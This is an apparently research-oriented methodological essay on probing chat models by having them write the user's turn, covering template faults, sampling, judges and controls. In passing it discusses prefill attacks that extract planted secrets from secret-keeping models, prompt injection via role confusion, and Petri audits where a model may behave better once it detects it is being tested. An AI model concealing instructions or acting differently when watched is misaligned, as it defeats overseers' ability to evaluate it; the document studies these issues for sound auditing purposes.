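| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | Opening marker, "user", line break | Opening marker, "model", line break, empty reasoning section |

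Changing the role to "user" in the string in the last column would produce a correct user header only for Qwen2.5. The gpt-oss header would lack its message marker, and Gemma 4's user turn would begin with a reasoning section.

### Faults that are easy to miss

Losing the line break is probably the mildest fault. The model may write the break itself and carry on, or it may treat "user" as an ordinary word and continue the text from there. The *gemma4 reasoning parser* in vLLM, a program for running models, treats the line break as part of the header. Gemma 4's strings also begin with a start-of-text token. Someone who builds the string by hand can forget this token, or include it twice if the software adds one too. Either mistake gives the model an input unlike those it trained on.

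A chat template can add a system prompt without the experimenter's knowledge. Harmony's standard system prompt identifies a gpt-oss model as ChatGPT, gives the date and sets the reasoning level. OpenAI tells people who run the models through a provider that they needn't worry about formatting, so they may never see this prompt. A user turn generated after it reflects the model's predictions about who writes to ChatGPT, which may differ from its predictions about users when it has no context.

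The token that ends the assistant's answer also matters. When gpt-oss finishes an answer, it writes a return marker, which signals the software to stop. OpenAI instructs developers to replace this marker with the ordinary end marker when they add the answer to the conversation. If an experimenter skips that step, the model has to continue the conversation after a signal that it is over.

A user's message should end with the ordinary end marker, but gpt-oss also writes that marker between its reasoning and its answer. Software set up for assistant turns therefore doesn't stop at that marker, so the saved "user turn" may continue into the assistant's reply. A judge model would then score both together.

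Both companies tell developers to delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns, except during tool calls. If the experimenter keeps it, the conversation contains a long passage of work on the task, and the model can easily continue that work after a user header.

A prefilled turn can cause problems if its opening ends with a space. Tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, usually attach the space before a word to the word itself. After the opening "But last time it", the model can write "went" and the space before it as one token. If the experimenter accidentally types a space after "it", the model has to write "went" without its usual space, after a separate space token, and that sequence is rare in its training data. An opening that stops in the middle of a word can cause the same problem.

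### An open header in gpt-oss

In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the sum of 2 and 2. The string contains an opening marker, the word "user", the message marker, the question and an end marker, followed by another opening marker and the word "assistant". The model continues from there, first writing a channel marker and the name of a *channel*, which indicates what sort of text comes next. The channel is "analysis" for private reasoning, "final" for the answer, or "commentary", mostly for tool calls. The model then writes the message marker and the text. User messages in these examples have no channel, so only the user's own words should follow "user" and the message marker.

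Shekkizhar and colleagues illustrate their probe with Qwen-style markers, appending an opening marker and the word "user". They report using modified chat templates that let the model continue from there. Doing the same in Harmony would leave the header open. Both gpt-oss user turns they print begin with a channel marker, the word "analysis" and a message marker, which is how the model begins an assistant turn when it reasons.

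Those tokens are also the natural way to finish an open header. After a complete header, they would put a second message marker in a single message, which doesn't fit the format. The model could still make that mistake, so the output suggests that the header was open but doesn't prove it. Checking the modified template would show whether it was.

Assistant-only loss could lead gpt-oss to finish a user header as if it were the assistant's, because it trains a model on what follows the word "assistant" but not on what follows "user". The standard system prompt may also contribute. It lists the channels and includes the line "Channel must be included for every message." A model that applied this instruction to the user's message would write exactly what the published examples contain.

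Let c be the conversation, o the open header, h whatever the model adds to complete it, and u the text that follows. Then

p(u | c, o) = Σₕ p(h | c, o) × p(u | c, o, h).

A complete header fixes h as the message marker alone. With an open header, the model generates h, which determines what kind of text comes next. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to the channel marker and 40% to the message marker, greedy decoding always picks the channel marker, and the user message that might have followed the message marker never appears.

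The fault could affect a large part of the results. The judge labelled about 3,940 of 5,612 gpt-oss user turns (70.2%) as restatements of the assistant's answer. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe this as an identity failure, in which the model keeps its assistant voice despite the change of role. If most of these turns begin with the channel marker, many may instead be reasoning that the model produced because the header was left open. The size of the effect is unknown, but the turns that begin with the marker could be counted without a new experiment.

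An open header could also raise the follow-up rate. For example, the gpt-oss turn that continues a chemistry problem was counted as a genuine follow-up despite its channel marker. The assistant text before it, which starts "We need to count chiral compounds", reads like private reasoning. If that reasoning stayed in the conversation, the model could continue it in the user turn.

The same fault might explain why sampling hardly helped gpt-oss on some tasks. Even at temperature 1, the 120-billion-parameter model's follow-up rate on GSM8K was 0.1%. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that in such contexts the gpt-oss models have not learned these continuations "at any probability". But if the model is almost certain to write the channel marker after "user", a thousand samples may contain no ordinary user message, even though the model might write good follow-ups once the header is complete.

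All of this is inference, but researchers can test it. They could first read the probabilities of the channel marker and the message marker immediately after "user". Then they could regenerate the user turns from the same saved answers, once with the message marker in place and once more without the system prompt's line about channels. A sharp fall in restatements would show that formatting produced much of the 70.2%. If the model still checked the answer's format after a complete header, the case for an identity failure would be much stronger.

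### The same check on Gemma 4

Gemma 4 31B also wrote reasoning markers in the informal trials with prefilled user turns. An open header can't be the cause there, because the user's message already contained "I have a problem." when the model wrote an empty reasoning section and offered to help.

That empty section matches the one the template puts at the start of this model's assistant turns when reasoning is off. Google added it to the template because the larger Gemma 4 models sometimes produce "ghost" reasoning sections even with reasoning off. Since these models are known to misplace reasoning markers in ordinary use, a marker in a user's message is weak evidence that the model is writing that message in the assistant's character.

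The offer of help may depend on the reasoning marker, even though it looks like better evidence. In the documented format, an empty reasoning section appears only in assistant turns, so once the model has written one, an assistant's reply is the obvious continuation. A researcher could test this by setting the marker's probability to zero while the model writes as the user. If the model still offered help, the marker would not be the cause. The two smallest Gemma 4 models would be a useful comparison because their template doesn't add the empty section.

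In the other failed trial, the model repeated the word "own" after "I have a problem. I". A missing line break, a faulty start token or a stray space after the "I" could each have contributed. If both trials used the same header, the problem is more likely to be at the end of the opening, since the two openings differed only there. A stray space would be invisible in a printed transcript, so the experimenter would need to record the exact tokens the model received.

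### Style as a cue to the speaker

Correcting the header may not be enough to keep a model in the user's role, because models also infer who is speaking from how the text is written. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) trained a linear classifier, or *probe*, to recognise the role from a model's internal activations. The training data placed the same passages of web text inside the tags for each of five roles, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

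They applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening that included reasoning by gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no tags, the average was 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the average was again 85%, and the probability that the passages were user text was only 2%.

This was a single conversation, but Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in 200 real conversations with each of four models. User-style text still had a 76–88% probability of being the user's even when the tags marked it as tool output.

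The first few words of a generated user turn may therefore matter more than its header. Once gpt-oss has written "We need to", its activations probably resemble those for its own reasoning, and it will tend to keep reasoning. An open header could start the reasoning, and its style could then keep it going. Experimenters should also be able to use this effect, since an opening in a convincingly human style may keep the model in the user's role better than a bare header does.

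The effect of the header alone varies between models. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, a user or a system message. The activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two in 13 of 25 open-weight models.

For comparison, they also changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text. In the 12 models without a distinct assistant version, this changed the next-token predictions by a median of 81% as much as switching the text from an assistant to a user message did. In the seven models that could also tell which messages were their own, the figure was 8%. These tests used text the models read, not text they wrote. Still, a model that is influenced so little by the header would probably write user turns that sound much like its assistant turns.

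Both gpt-oss models are among the seven that recognised their own messages. This is compatible with the gardening result, because a model can use headers and still give them less weight than style. Li and colleagues kept the style constant, so the header was the only cue. Ye and colleagues made the tags and the style conflict, and the style had the stronger effect.

Other cues also complicate comparisons. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that models use different mixtures of content and structure to infer who sent a message. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that models fine-tuned to distinguish system text from user text often relied on the type of task and on how close the text was to the beginning. The same user header might therefore have different effects in an empty context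 and at the end of a long conversation.

### Three explanations for low follow-up rates

Shekkizhar and colleagues consider three ways training and formatting could keep the follow-up rate low, one of which is training mostly on single exchanges. They say this fits their view, because a model that never trained on follow-ups has not learned to anticipate them. They also note that CollabLLM training raised the rate.

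However, the model may have learned from that training only that a second user header doesn't begin a new conversation, a fact about the format that it could learn without understanding users any better.

Another possibility is that the end-of-turn token after the assistant's answer has come to signal a finished conversation. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that, if this were the whole explanation, models with the same template should have similar follow-up rates. The Qwen3.5 models share a template, but their rates range from 0.0% to 13.1%.

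The upper end of that range comes from Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA Diamond (26 of 198 user turns). The same model's rate on GPQA Main was slightly higher, at 14.7%.

The spread rules out the idea that the template fixes the rate regardless of the model and the questions. It doesn't rule out a large template effect, because a template influences a model only through what the model learned about it in training. Eight models of different sizes could have learned the same convention to different degrees. If r(m, d, t) is the follow-up rate of model m on questions d with template t, the effect of changing the template to t′ is

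r(m, d, t) − r(m, d, t′).

The Qwen comparison changes m and d but never t, so it provides no estimate of this difference.

The comparison with gpt-oss doesn't do much to rule out a template effect either. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that gpt-oss has much higher follow-up rates on GPQA than most Qwen models, although all the models use formats with role headers. But gpt-oss's Harmony format differs from Qwen's at the point where the header may have been left open, and at least one of the GPQA follow-ups is private reasoning, so the higher rates could also come from the template.

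Their strongest reply is an experiment that cut the assistant's answers short. If an end-of-turn token still followed the shortened answers, a model that treated that token as the end of the conversation should not have produced more follow-ups. GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b produced many more, so the token can't be decisive for them. Qwen3.5-27B didn't react at all, so the explanation remains possible for that model, whose repeated questions it fits best.

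The remaining explanation is that some developers may have trained their models to expect a new, independent request after the user header, and others a continuation of the conversation. Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out without the post-training data, but they cite the higher follow-up rates on recorded conversations as indirect evidence against it. However, if a recorded conversation has several user turns, a model trained to expect a new request could learn from them that the header precedes a continuation, which would also raise its follow-up rate.

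### When a template effect is a confound

Shekkizhar and colleagues write that near-zero rates may well reflect single-exchange training data or template conventions. They consider this "far from being a confound", because the metric is meant to reveal how training has shaped the model's default output. Whether they are right depends on the *construct*, the property the experiment is supposed to measure.

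A developer may have trained a model to predict a new request after its standard user header. If the probe is meant to measure what the model writes there by default, it should detect this convention, which is part of the model's default behaviour. If the probe is meant to measure whether the model has information about how users react to answers, the convention is a confound because it can hide that information.

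An experimenter's own formatting error is a confound in both cases. For example, a Harmony header left open is the experimenter's mistake rather than a convention gpt-oss learned from its developers, and the text after it isn't the model's default user turn. The argument that the probe should detect training artefacts therefore doesn't apply to such errors.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also draw conclusions that a model's default behaviour after a user header is not enough to support. For example, they argue that a larger model will not necessarily be a better partner when models converse with each other. But models in such systems normally write after an assistant header, often with instructions about their role. A Qwen model that repeats the question after a user header might respond sensibly to a partner's answer when it writes after an assistant header.

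Presenting the same conversation as a plain-text transcript, with speakers' names and no special tokens, can help show whether a model repeats the question because of a habit tied to the template or because it lacks the information to write a follow-up. If the model then writes follow-ups that it never wrote after the user header, it already had the information. If it still repeats the question, the template is a less likely cause, though the model could still simply be copying.

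## Sampling settings, prompt wording and scoring

Qwen3.5-27B has a follow-up rate of 0% at temperature 0 and 22% at temperature 1 on the same 1,319 maths problems, with the same weights and user header. The opening words of a prefilled turn and the choice of judge model can change a result just as much.

### What greedy decoding misses

Suppose the assistant has just solved the problem about John's arm-wrestling matches, and the first token after the user header can be only one of five. The temperature 1 column gives the model's own probabilities, and the other columns show how lower temperatures change them.

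| Next token | What it begins | Temperature 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 (greedy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "John" | A copy of the question | 60% | 75.1% | 97.9% | 100% |
| End-of-turn token | An empty message | 18% | 13.4% | 1.8% | 0% |
| "Why" | A follow-up | 10% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| "Can" | A follow-up | 7% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| "So" | A follow-up | 5% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0% |
| All follow-ups | | 22% | 11.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

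At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p(i) with

p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T),

which strengthens whatever was already most likely if T is below 1. At temperature 0 it always picks "John", and the model goes on to copy the question. An experimenter could run a thousand problems like this one and record a follow-up rate of 0%, although follow-ups hold 22% of the probability.

Greedy decoding can miss the kind of turn the model writes most often. If "John", the start of a copy of the question, had a 30% probability and ten different follow-up openings had 6% each, 60% of samples at temperature 1 would begin a follow-up, but greedy decoding would copy the question every time.

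Shekkizhar and colleagues ran all eight Qwen3.5 models at four temperatures, with one sample per question. These are the follow-up rates for five of them, in per cent:

| Questions and temperature | 0.8B | 9B | 27B | 122B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, temperature 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K, temperature 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K, temperature 0.7 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 | 14.0 |
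| GSM8K, temperature 1 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 18.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, temperature 0 | 0.5 | 13.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, temperature 0.3 | 24.2 | 15.2 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, temperature 0.7 | 32.3 | 16.2 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| GPQA Diamond, temperature 1 | 16.2 | 19.7 | 35.9 | 3.5 | 12.1 |

Qwen3.5-27B's results on GSM8K follow the same pattern as the example but fall faster as the temperature drops. That would happen if its follow-ups were spread over many more than three openings.

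On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the models depends on the temperature. Qwen3.5-9B has the highest rate at temperature 0, the 0.8B model at 0.3 and 0.7, and the 27B model at 1. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-9B as an outlier within its family, but this is true only at temperature 0. On IFBench, the 397B model has the highest rate at every temperature, rising from 9.7% to 43.7%.

The sweep also gives better support than the greedy results for their claim that follow-ups and accuracy are largely separate. Qwen3.5-27B, 35B and 122B all solve between 95.8% and 95.9% of the GSM8K problems. All three have a follow-up rate of zero under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 their rates are 22.0%, 5.5% and 3.3%, respectively.

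A 22% follow-up rate is an average over problems. With one sample per problem, it could mean that every problem has about a 22% chance of a follow-up, or that half have a 44% chance and the rest have none. Sampling each problem many times would distinguish these cases and show whether follow-ups are concentrated on problems where the answer leaves something to ask about.

Raising the temperature doesn't always help. At temperature 1, the rate for gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K was still only 0.1%, or about one of the 1,319 problems, perhaps because of an open header.

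A higher rate can also come from less coherent text. Cywiński and colleagues found small gains when they sampled their secret-keeping models at high temperatures, with the auditor's score rising from 13.4% to 23.0% on the encoded instruction and from 50.5% to 59.8% on the user's gender. They attribute this to less coherent output. For example, the gender model sometimes produced a gendered emoji, and the encoded-instruction model often revealed its hidden instruction by following it instead of answering the question. Neither result means that temperature weakened the secrecy itself.

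Incoherence may also explain why Qwen3.5-0.8B's follow-up rate on GPQA Diamond fell from 64 of 198 questions at temperature 0.7 to 32 at temperature 1. The judge's labels at each temperature would show what replaced the lost follow-ups.

Besides applying a temperature, many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which also affects the results. *Top-p sampling* at 0.8 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 80%. In the example with John, that leaves "John", the end-of-turn token and "Why", so the share of follow-ups at temperature 1 drops from 22% to about 11%.

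### Loops

Greedy decoding also makes it hard for a model to stop repeating itself. Language models give a higher probability to a word or phrase that the text has already repeated, and each repetition raises it further. Suppose a model is repeating the word "own", and the probability of another "own" climbs from 50% to 90% and then levels off at 99%. Under greedy decoding the loop would never end, because "own" remains the most likely token at every step. At temperature 1, the model would write about a hundred more copies on average after reaching 99% before moving on.

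When Gemma 4 wrote the user's turn, it repeated "own" endlessly, which could be a loop of this kind. We don't have the sampling settings for the informal trials, so we can't tell whether a higher temperature would have ended it.

Qwen's copied questions are less obviously loops, but they work in a similar way, since each copied word makes the next one more likely. Even at temperature 1, the model completes the copy of a 60-token question 55% of the time if every token has a probability of 99%. Most of the other samples would probably be altered versions of the question, because a model that departs from the copy halfway through has already written half a question. The first token after the header therefore largely determines whether a follow-up is possible.

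### How precise the rates are

Qwen3.5-9B's greedy rate of 13.1% on GPQA Diamond comes from 26 follow-ups to 198 questions. A different set of 198 similar questions would give a somewhat different number. A standard way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of questions and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 26/198, it runs from about 9% to 19%.

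The same calculation shows which of the differences between models are too large to be chance:

| GPQA Diamond | Follow-ups in 198 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, temperature 0 | 26 | 13.1% | 9–19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, temperature 0 | 3 | 1.5% | 1–4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, temperature 1 | 39 | 19.7% | 15–26% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, temperature 1 | 71 | 35.9% | 29–43% |
| gpt-oss-20b, temperature 0 | 41 | 20.7% | 16–27% |
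| gpt-oss-120b, temperature 0 | 33 | 16.7% | 12–22% |

Which of the two Qwen models ranks higher depends on the temperature, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The order of the gpt-oss models, though, could easily reverse with new questions.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. A lenient judge or an error in the template would shift the scores on every question in the same direction without widening the intervals.

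They also assume that each result is independent of the others. GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main, so Qwen3.5-9B's 14.7% on Main partly repeats its 13.1% on Diamond. If the shared questions gave the same results both times, the other 250 questions produced 40 follow-ups, or 16%. Those 250 questions are a replication, and their rate agrees with the Diamond result.

Repeated greedy runs cause a similar problem. Cywiński and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each gender model, with ten responses to each of 100 prompts. For the prefilled turns they used temperature 0, so each prompt should produce the same completion all ten times. The secret-keeping model therefore supplied at most about 100 different completions, and a confidence interval that treats all 1,000 as independent could be up to three times too narrow.

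### Choosing the opening words

Small differences in the wording of a prefilled turn can matter a great deal. Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings for the assistant's reply on each type of secret. For the user's turn, they varied both the opening and the assistant's message before it, and tested every combination.

| Secret | Assistant openings tried | Success on validation questions | Combinations tried for the user's turn |
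|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 10 | 0% for all ten | 100 |
| Encoded instruction | 10 | 98–100% | 25 |
| User's gender | 10 | 44.6–88.0% | 100 |

For the user's gender, the most successful opening ended with "The gender I've concluded for you is:" and the least successful with "My analysis shows your gender is:", though most people would consider the two interchangeable. The ten openings averaged 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and only two exceeded 63%.

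The final score for assistant prefills on this secret was 95.5%, which is the success rate of the best opening on new questions. Testing on new questions was the right decision, because the winner might have been lucky with the validation set. But the score still describes only the wording that did best in the search. The average success rate over reasonable wordings measures how much a prefilled turn usually reveals, and here it is roughly 59%, compared with 88% to 95% for the winner.

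An auditor with an unknown secret can't run this search, because they would need to know the secret to check which wording works. They could tune the wording on models with known secrets and hope that it transfers. It may not, since user prefills succeeded on planted secrets but did poorly on the censored Qwen3 models.

The search also affects the comparison between the user's and the assistant's turn. User prefills did better on all three secrets by one to three percentage points, but they were the best of 100 combinations, while the assistant prefills were the best of 10. If success rates varied between wordings like independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10 about 1.5. The actual advantage is smaller because the 100 combinations reuse ten replies and ten openings, but it could still account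 for the whole gap.

The search does not undermine the gender result itself, because an untuned model would average near 50% across the female and male versions whatever the wording.

### What the opening carries into the rest of the turn

Opening words also tell the model who is writing. Let k be a kind of writer and w the opening. Then

P(k | w) ∝ P(k) × P(w | k).

Suppose 20% of the users a model writes are careless typists and the rest are careful, and careless typists are 50 times more likely to open with something like "hey can u". Given that opening, the probability that the user is a careless typist is 10 / (10 + 0.8), or about 93%. The rest of the message will then probably have missing capitals and dropped words, even if the model usually writes careful users. In the Qwen 3 trials, Qwen continued a broken-English opening in broken English, which is therefore weak evidence about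 the users it writes by default.

The subject carries over in the same way. When Marks and colleagues sampled user turns from Claude 3.5 Haiku, suspicious openings raised the share of turns that revealed the secret from 0.1% to 1.2%.

The assistant's message before the user's turn can also steer what the model writes as the user. In the gender test, the best-performing combination had the assistant decline to guess but add that the user surely knows the answer. The user's turn then opened with "For your information, I am:". Cywiński and colleagues wrote both lines, so the model was already in a conversation where the user is about to state a gender. This makes the prefill more effective, but the result then depends on these scripted lines rather than on the user header alone.

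### Realistic messages in unrealistic conversations

In Petri, an automated testing program, an auditor model writes the user's messages. The model under test may detect that no real person wrote them, and might then behave better than it would with a real user. Anthropic added a classifier to Petri that checks at every turn whether the auditor's behaviour is realistic.

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* (2026) tested whether better wording would solve the problem. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 briefly describe the opening message of each of many WildChat conversations, then trained base models to turn a description back into a message. They also gave Llama 3.1 405B, a base model they did not train further, many pairs of descriptions and messages as examples.

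A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared each generated message with the real one and had to pick the real one. It mistook messages from the base models for real ones much more often than messages from Claude Haiku 4.5, even when Haiku had many examples to imitate. This fits Kang's argument that base models write more like real users. All the generators did worse on requests for help with programming agents, which differ from most of WildChat.

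The researchers then gave the Llama generator to Petri's auditor for 50 audits of flattery and excessive agreement. The auditor described the message it needed, received several versions and sent one. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the audits with real conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation. The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which this judge picked the audit as the real one, and 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

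For the first message alone, the generator raised this rate from 23% to 47%. For whole conversations it brought no improvement.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the generator, it cited unrealistic behaviour by the user in 7% of transcripts, down from 21%. But it still noted that the conversations tested a harmful subject and developed too neatly. The neat development is probably the more reliable clue. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject but rarely the neat development, so real users do bring such subjects to chatbots, but their conversations seldom develop so neatly.

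A generated user turn can therefore look human by itself and still belong to a conversation that no person would have. The word-level measures on which UserLM-8b did well can't detect this.

Changing the setting may improve realism more than changing the wording. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests of whether a model cheats on programming tasks, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

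The win rate depends on how the experimenter asks the question. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* (2026) compared ten Petri transcripts with ten WildChat conversations in both orders. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever came second. Moving the Petri transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

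Averaging over both orders didn't remove the problem, because Sonnet 4.5 still preferred the Petri transcript in 28% to 45% of comparisons. But when it rated each transcript separately from 0 to 10, no Petri transcript scored higher than any real one, which corresponds to a win rate of zero.

These tests used long programming conversations, so the numbers may not carry over to single messages about personal problems. But Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge for the 47% figure, so the tests make that figure hard to take literally. The rise from 23% is more reliable if the order of presentation was the same with and without the generator, because a preference for the second option shown would then affect both figures.

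### Changing the judge

The measured share of genuine follow-ups also depends on which model judges the user turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues first scored 7,815 user turns from recorded conversations with GPT-5.4 nano, then rescored the same turns with the larger GPT-5.4 mini. The share judged to be genuine follow-ups fell from 26.6% to 18.5%.

The two judges agreed on 81.7% of the turns. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both reject most turns. *Kappa* corrects for this:

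κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two judges that accept 26.6% and 18.5% of turns at random would agree 64.7% of the time. Correcting the judges' actual agreement for chance gives a kappa of 0.48, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

GPT-5.4 mini and nano disagree more than the drop in the overall rate suggests. The totals imply that nano accepted but mini rejected about 13% of all turns, and that mini accepted but nano rejected about 5%. So mini rejected about half of the follow-ups that nano found.

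The effect also varied by model. Qwen's rates stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the rates for GLM-4.7 and the gpt-oss models fell sharply. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate dropped from 43.0% to 16.1% on Coval and from 21.2% to 4.8% on HealthBench. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore warn against treating the model's earlier lead on Coval as robust.

This weakens their argument that richer conversations bring out a latent ability. They based it on follow-up rates of 19% to 48% on recorded conversations. Both of gpt-oss-120b's old rates are in that range, but both of its new ones are below it. With the stricter judge, its rate is about the same on Coval (16.1%) as on GPQA Diamond (16.7%). The argument still holds for Qwen3.5-2B, whose rates are far higher on recorded conversations than on the benchmark questions.

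Human annotations support the switch. Five AI researchers labelled sets of 100 turns without seeing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided.

| Judge | Agreement with people, typical turns | Agreement with people, hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 79% (κ = 0.35) | 67% (κ = 0.26) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94% (κ = 0.77) | 87% (κ = 0.69) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 77% (κ = 0.48) |

GPT-5.4 mini agreed with people 90.5% of the time across both kinds of turn, with a kappa of 0.73. It appeared to do better than the full GPT-5.4, but that is less certain because the hard cases deliberately included turns on which nano and GPT-5.4 disagreed. On each of those turns, one of the two had to differ from the human, so the selection lowered their combined agreement in a way that it didn't lower GPT-5.4 mini's.

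Shekkizhar and colleagues did not measure how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining disagreement is the judge's error. A person could reasonably classify some turns either way, such as the private reasoning about a chemistry problem that even the stricter judge counted as a genuine follow-up.

Agreement between GPT-5.4 mini and people on the eight detailed labels was only 58.5%, so the apparent difference between gpt-oss and GLM is much less reliable. The evidence for Qwen's repetition is more reliable because an automatic comparison identifies exact copies before they go to the judge.

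High agreement does not guarantee an accurate rate when follow-ups are rare. If r is the true rate, s the share of real follow-ups that the judge accepts and f the share of other turns that it accepts by mistake, the measured rate is

s r + f (1 − r).

If f is 4%, a model that never wrote a follow-up would still score 4%. That is close to gpt-oss-120b's 4.8% on HealthBench, so a rate this low could consist largely of turns accepted by mistake. A measured rate of zero is easier to trust in this respect because it includes no accepted turns.

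### Two baselines for the same model

Shekkizhar and colleagues report two rates for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond with full answers, and the difference between them is harder to explain. The rate is 20.7% (41 questions) in the main results and 1.0% (2 questions) in the experiment with cut-off answers, although the model, questions and decoding method are the same. They don't explain the difference in the captions or in the discussion of the results.

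The two sets of results overlap for five models on three sets of questions, which gives fifteen pairs of scores. Eleven pairs differ, but only gpt-oss-20b has a difference of more than four percentage points. Greedy decoding on the same saved answers should produce almost no variation, so the researchers may have regenerated the answers for the second experiment.

Some of the differences could arise if the earlier judge scored some of the reported results. GLM-4.7's rate on IFBench is 4.7% in the cut-off experiment's companion test and 1.3% in the main results, as expected if only the main results used the stricter judge. But gpt-oss-20b's rate on GPQA Diamond differs in the opposite direction, and by far too much for a change of judge to explain. Shekkizhar and colleagues also state that their tables use GPT-5.4 mini.

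Another possibility is that someone copied 20.7% into the wrong row. The main results list 20.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7% for gpt-oss-120b, but the table for the experiment with cut-off answers lists 20.7% for gpt-oss-120b. The saved user turns would show whether there was a copying error.

Cutting the answer short raised the rate for gpt-oss-120b to 65.7%, an increase of 45 or 49 percentage points depending on the baseline, so the choice of baseline makes little difference.

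## Controls and reporting that would make results comparable

Shekkizhar and colleagues published two follow-up rates for gpt-oss-20b on the same questions, 20.7% and 1.0%. Fuller reporting would show which is right, but it wouldn't explain the rate, which could still come from copying or unfinished text. To rule out such explanations, an experimenter needs a control, a second run that changes only one thing.

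### Which control each claim needs

| Claim about the user turns | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| They reproduce training data | The model is writing new text in a familiar genre | Similar texts that the model never trained on, scored by both the chat model and its base model |
| They reveal what the assistant conceals | The opening words invite a guess that any model would make | The same prompt, given to the same model before the fine-tuning that planted the secret |
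| They anticipate the user's reaction | The same words would follow any answer | Shuffled answers, or answers cut at the end of a sentence |
| The assistant's character has taken over | The style comes from pre-training, or from a fault in the header | The base model, a second rendering of the template, and swapped role labels |
| They resemble real users | The judge prefers fluent writing, or the instruction supplied the behaviour | Real people's messages from the same conversations, scored in the same way |

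The right control depends on the claim. A base model is the right comparison for a claim about post-training in general, but not for one about a planted secret, because it lacks all of the secret-keeping model's post-training as well as the secret. With the encoded instruction, only a comparison with the untuned chat model could show how much of the score came from skill at decoding.

To shuffle answers, the experimenter shows the model a question with a different answer, a′, and lets it write the user's message. The judge then sees that message next to the original answer, a, and decides whether it is a reaction to a. "Can you continue?" would often pass, but an objection to a particular step in a′ would not. The useful quantity is

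(follow-up rate with the true answer) − (follow-up rate with the shuffled answer).

If the two rates are 20% and 15%, only five percentage points depend on what the answer said. The replacement should answer the same question, since an irrelevant answer would give the user something new to complain about. Open-ended questions work best, because two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem contain much the same steps, so a remark about one would fit the other.

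Swapping labels separates the effect of the header from the effect of the conversation. In the example about freezing rice, the person's question would go under the assistant header and the advice under the user header. The next turn would then belong to the person who asked, but under an assistant header. If the model writes another question there, it is following the conversation, but if it writes more advice, the header is probably the stronger influence.

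The second rendering can be a plain transcript. An effect that appears in only one format may come from a habit tied to that format or from a mistake in building it.

### What a report should state

| What to state | What its omission could hide |
|---|---|
| The exact token string, as token numbers | An open header, a missing line break or a stray space |
| The system prompt, including any text the template adds | That the "default" user is someone writing to ChatGPT |
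| The model version and numerical precision | A silent update, or a compressed copy of the weights |
| The inference software and its version | A bug, or a template that the software altered |
| Temperature, top-p and other decoding settings | That a rate of 0% would be 22% at another temperature |
| The stopping rule and length limit | An assistant reply that counts as part of the user's message |
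| The number of samples per item | Whether a 22% rate comes from all the questions or only some |
| How the experimenter chose any opening words | That the score belongs to the best of 100 wordings |
| Exclusions, with counts | That the rate covers only turns that already looked human |
| The judge, its instructions and its agreement with people | A lenient judge, or one that is stricter with some models |
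| Counts of every label, for each model and question set | What the model wrote when it didn't write a follow-up |

Excluding some turns can change a result as much as changing the temperature does. Suppose a model writes 1,000 user turns, of which 700 copy the question and 60 are follow-ups. The follow-up rate is 6% of all turns, but 20% if the experimenter discards the copies first. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who sees only one can't compare it with another study's.

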